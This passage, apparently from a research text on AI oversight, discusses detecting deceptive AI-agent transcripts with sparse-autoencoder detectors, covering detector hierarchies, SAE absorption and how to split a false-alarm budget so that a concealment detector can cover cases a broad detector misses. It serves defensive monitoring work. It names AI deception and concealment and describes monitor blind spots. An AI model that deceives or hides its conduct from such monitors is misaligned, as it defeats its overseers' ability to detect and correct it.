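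A hierarchy avoids some of this problem. If the broad detector selects transcripts and narrow detectors only sort them by type, the narrow ones cannot add false alarms, but they also cannot recover transcripts that the broad detector missed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) therefore require the broad latent to be active whenever a narrower one beneath it is. They found that absorption often undermined such hierarchies in SAEs trained on images.

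The company could instead divide its false-alarm limit unequally. Suppose that concealment makes up 17% of deceptive transcripts, as in *AgentDecept*, and that the broad detector misses all of it but catches 50% of the rest. It catches about 42% of all deceptive transcripts. If the company gives the broad detector a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and adds a concealment detector at 0.2%, the total stays at about 1%. If each detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on its own cases, the pair catches about 44%. That small gain justifies a second detector only if it also appears on held-out transcripts, or if missing concealment is especially harmful.
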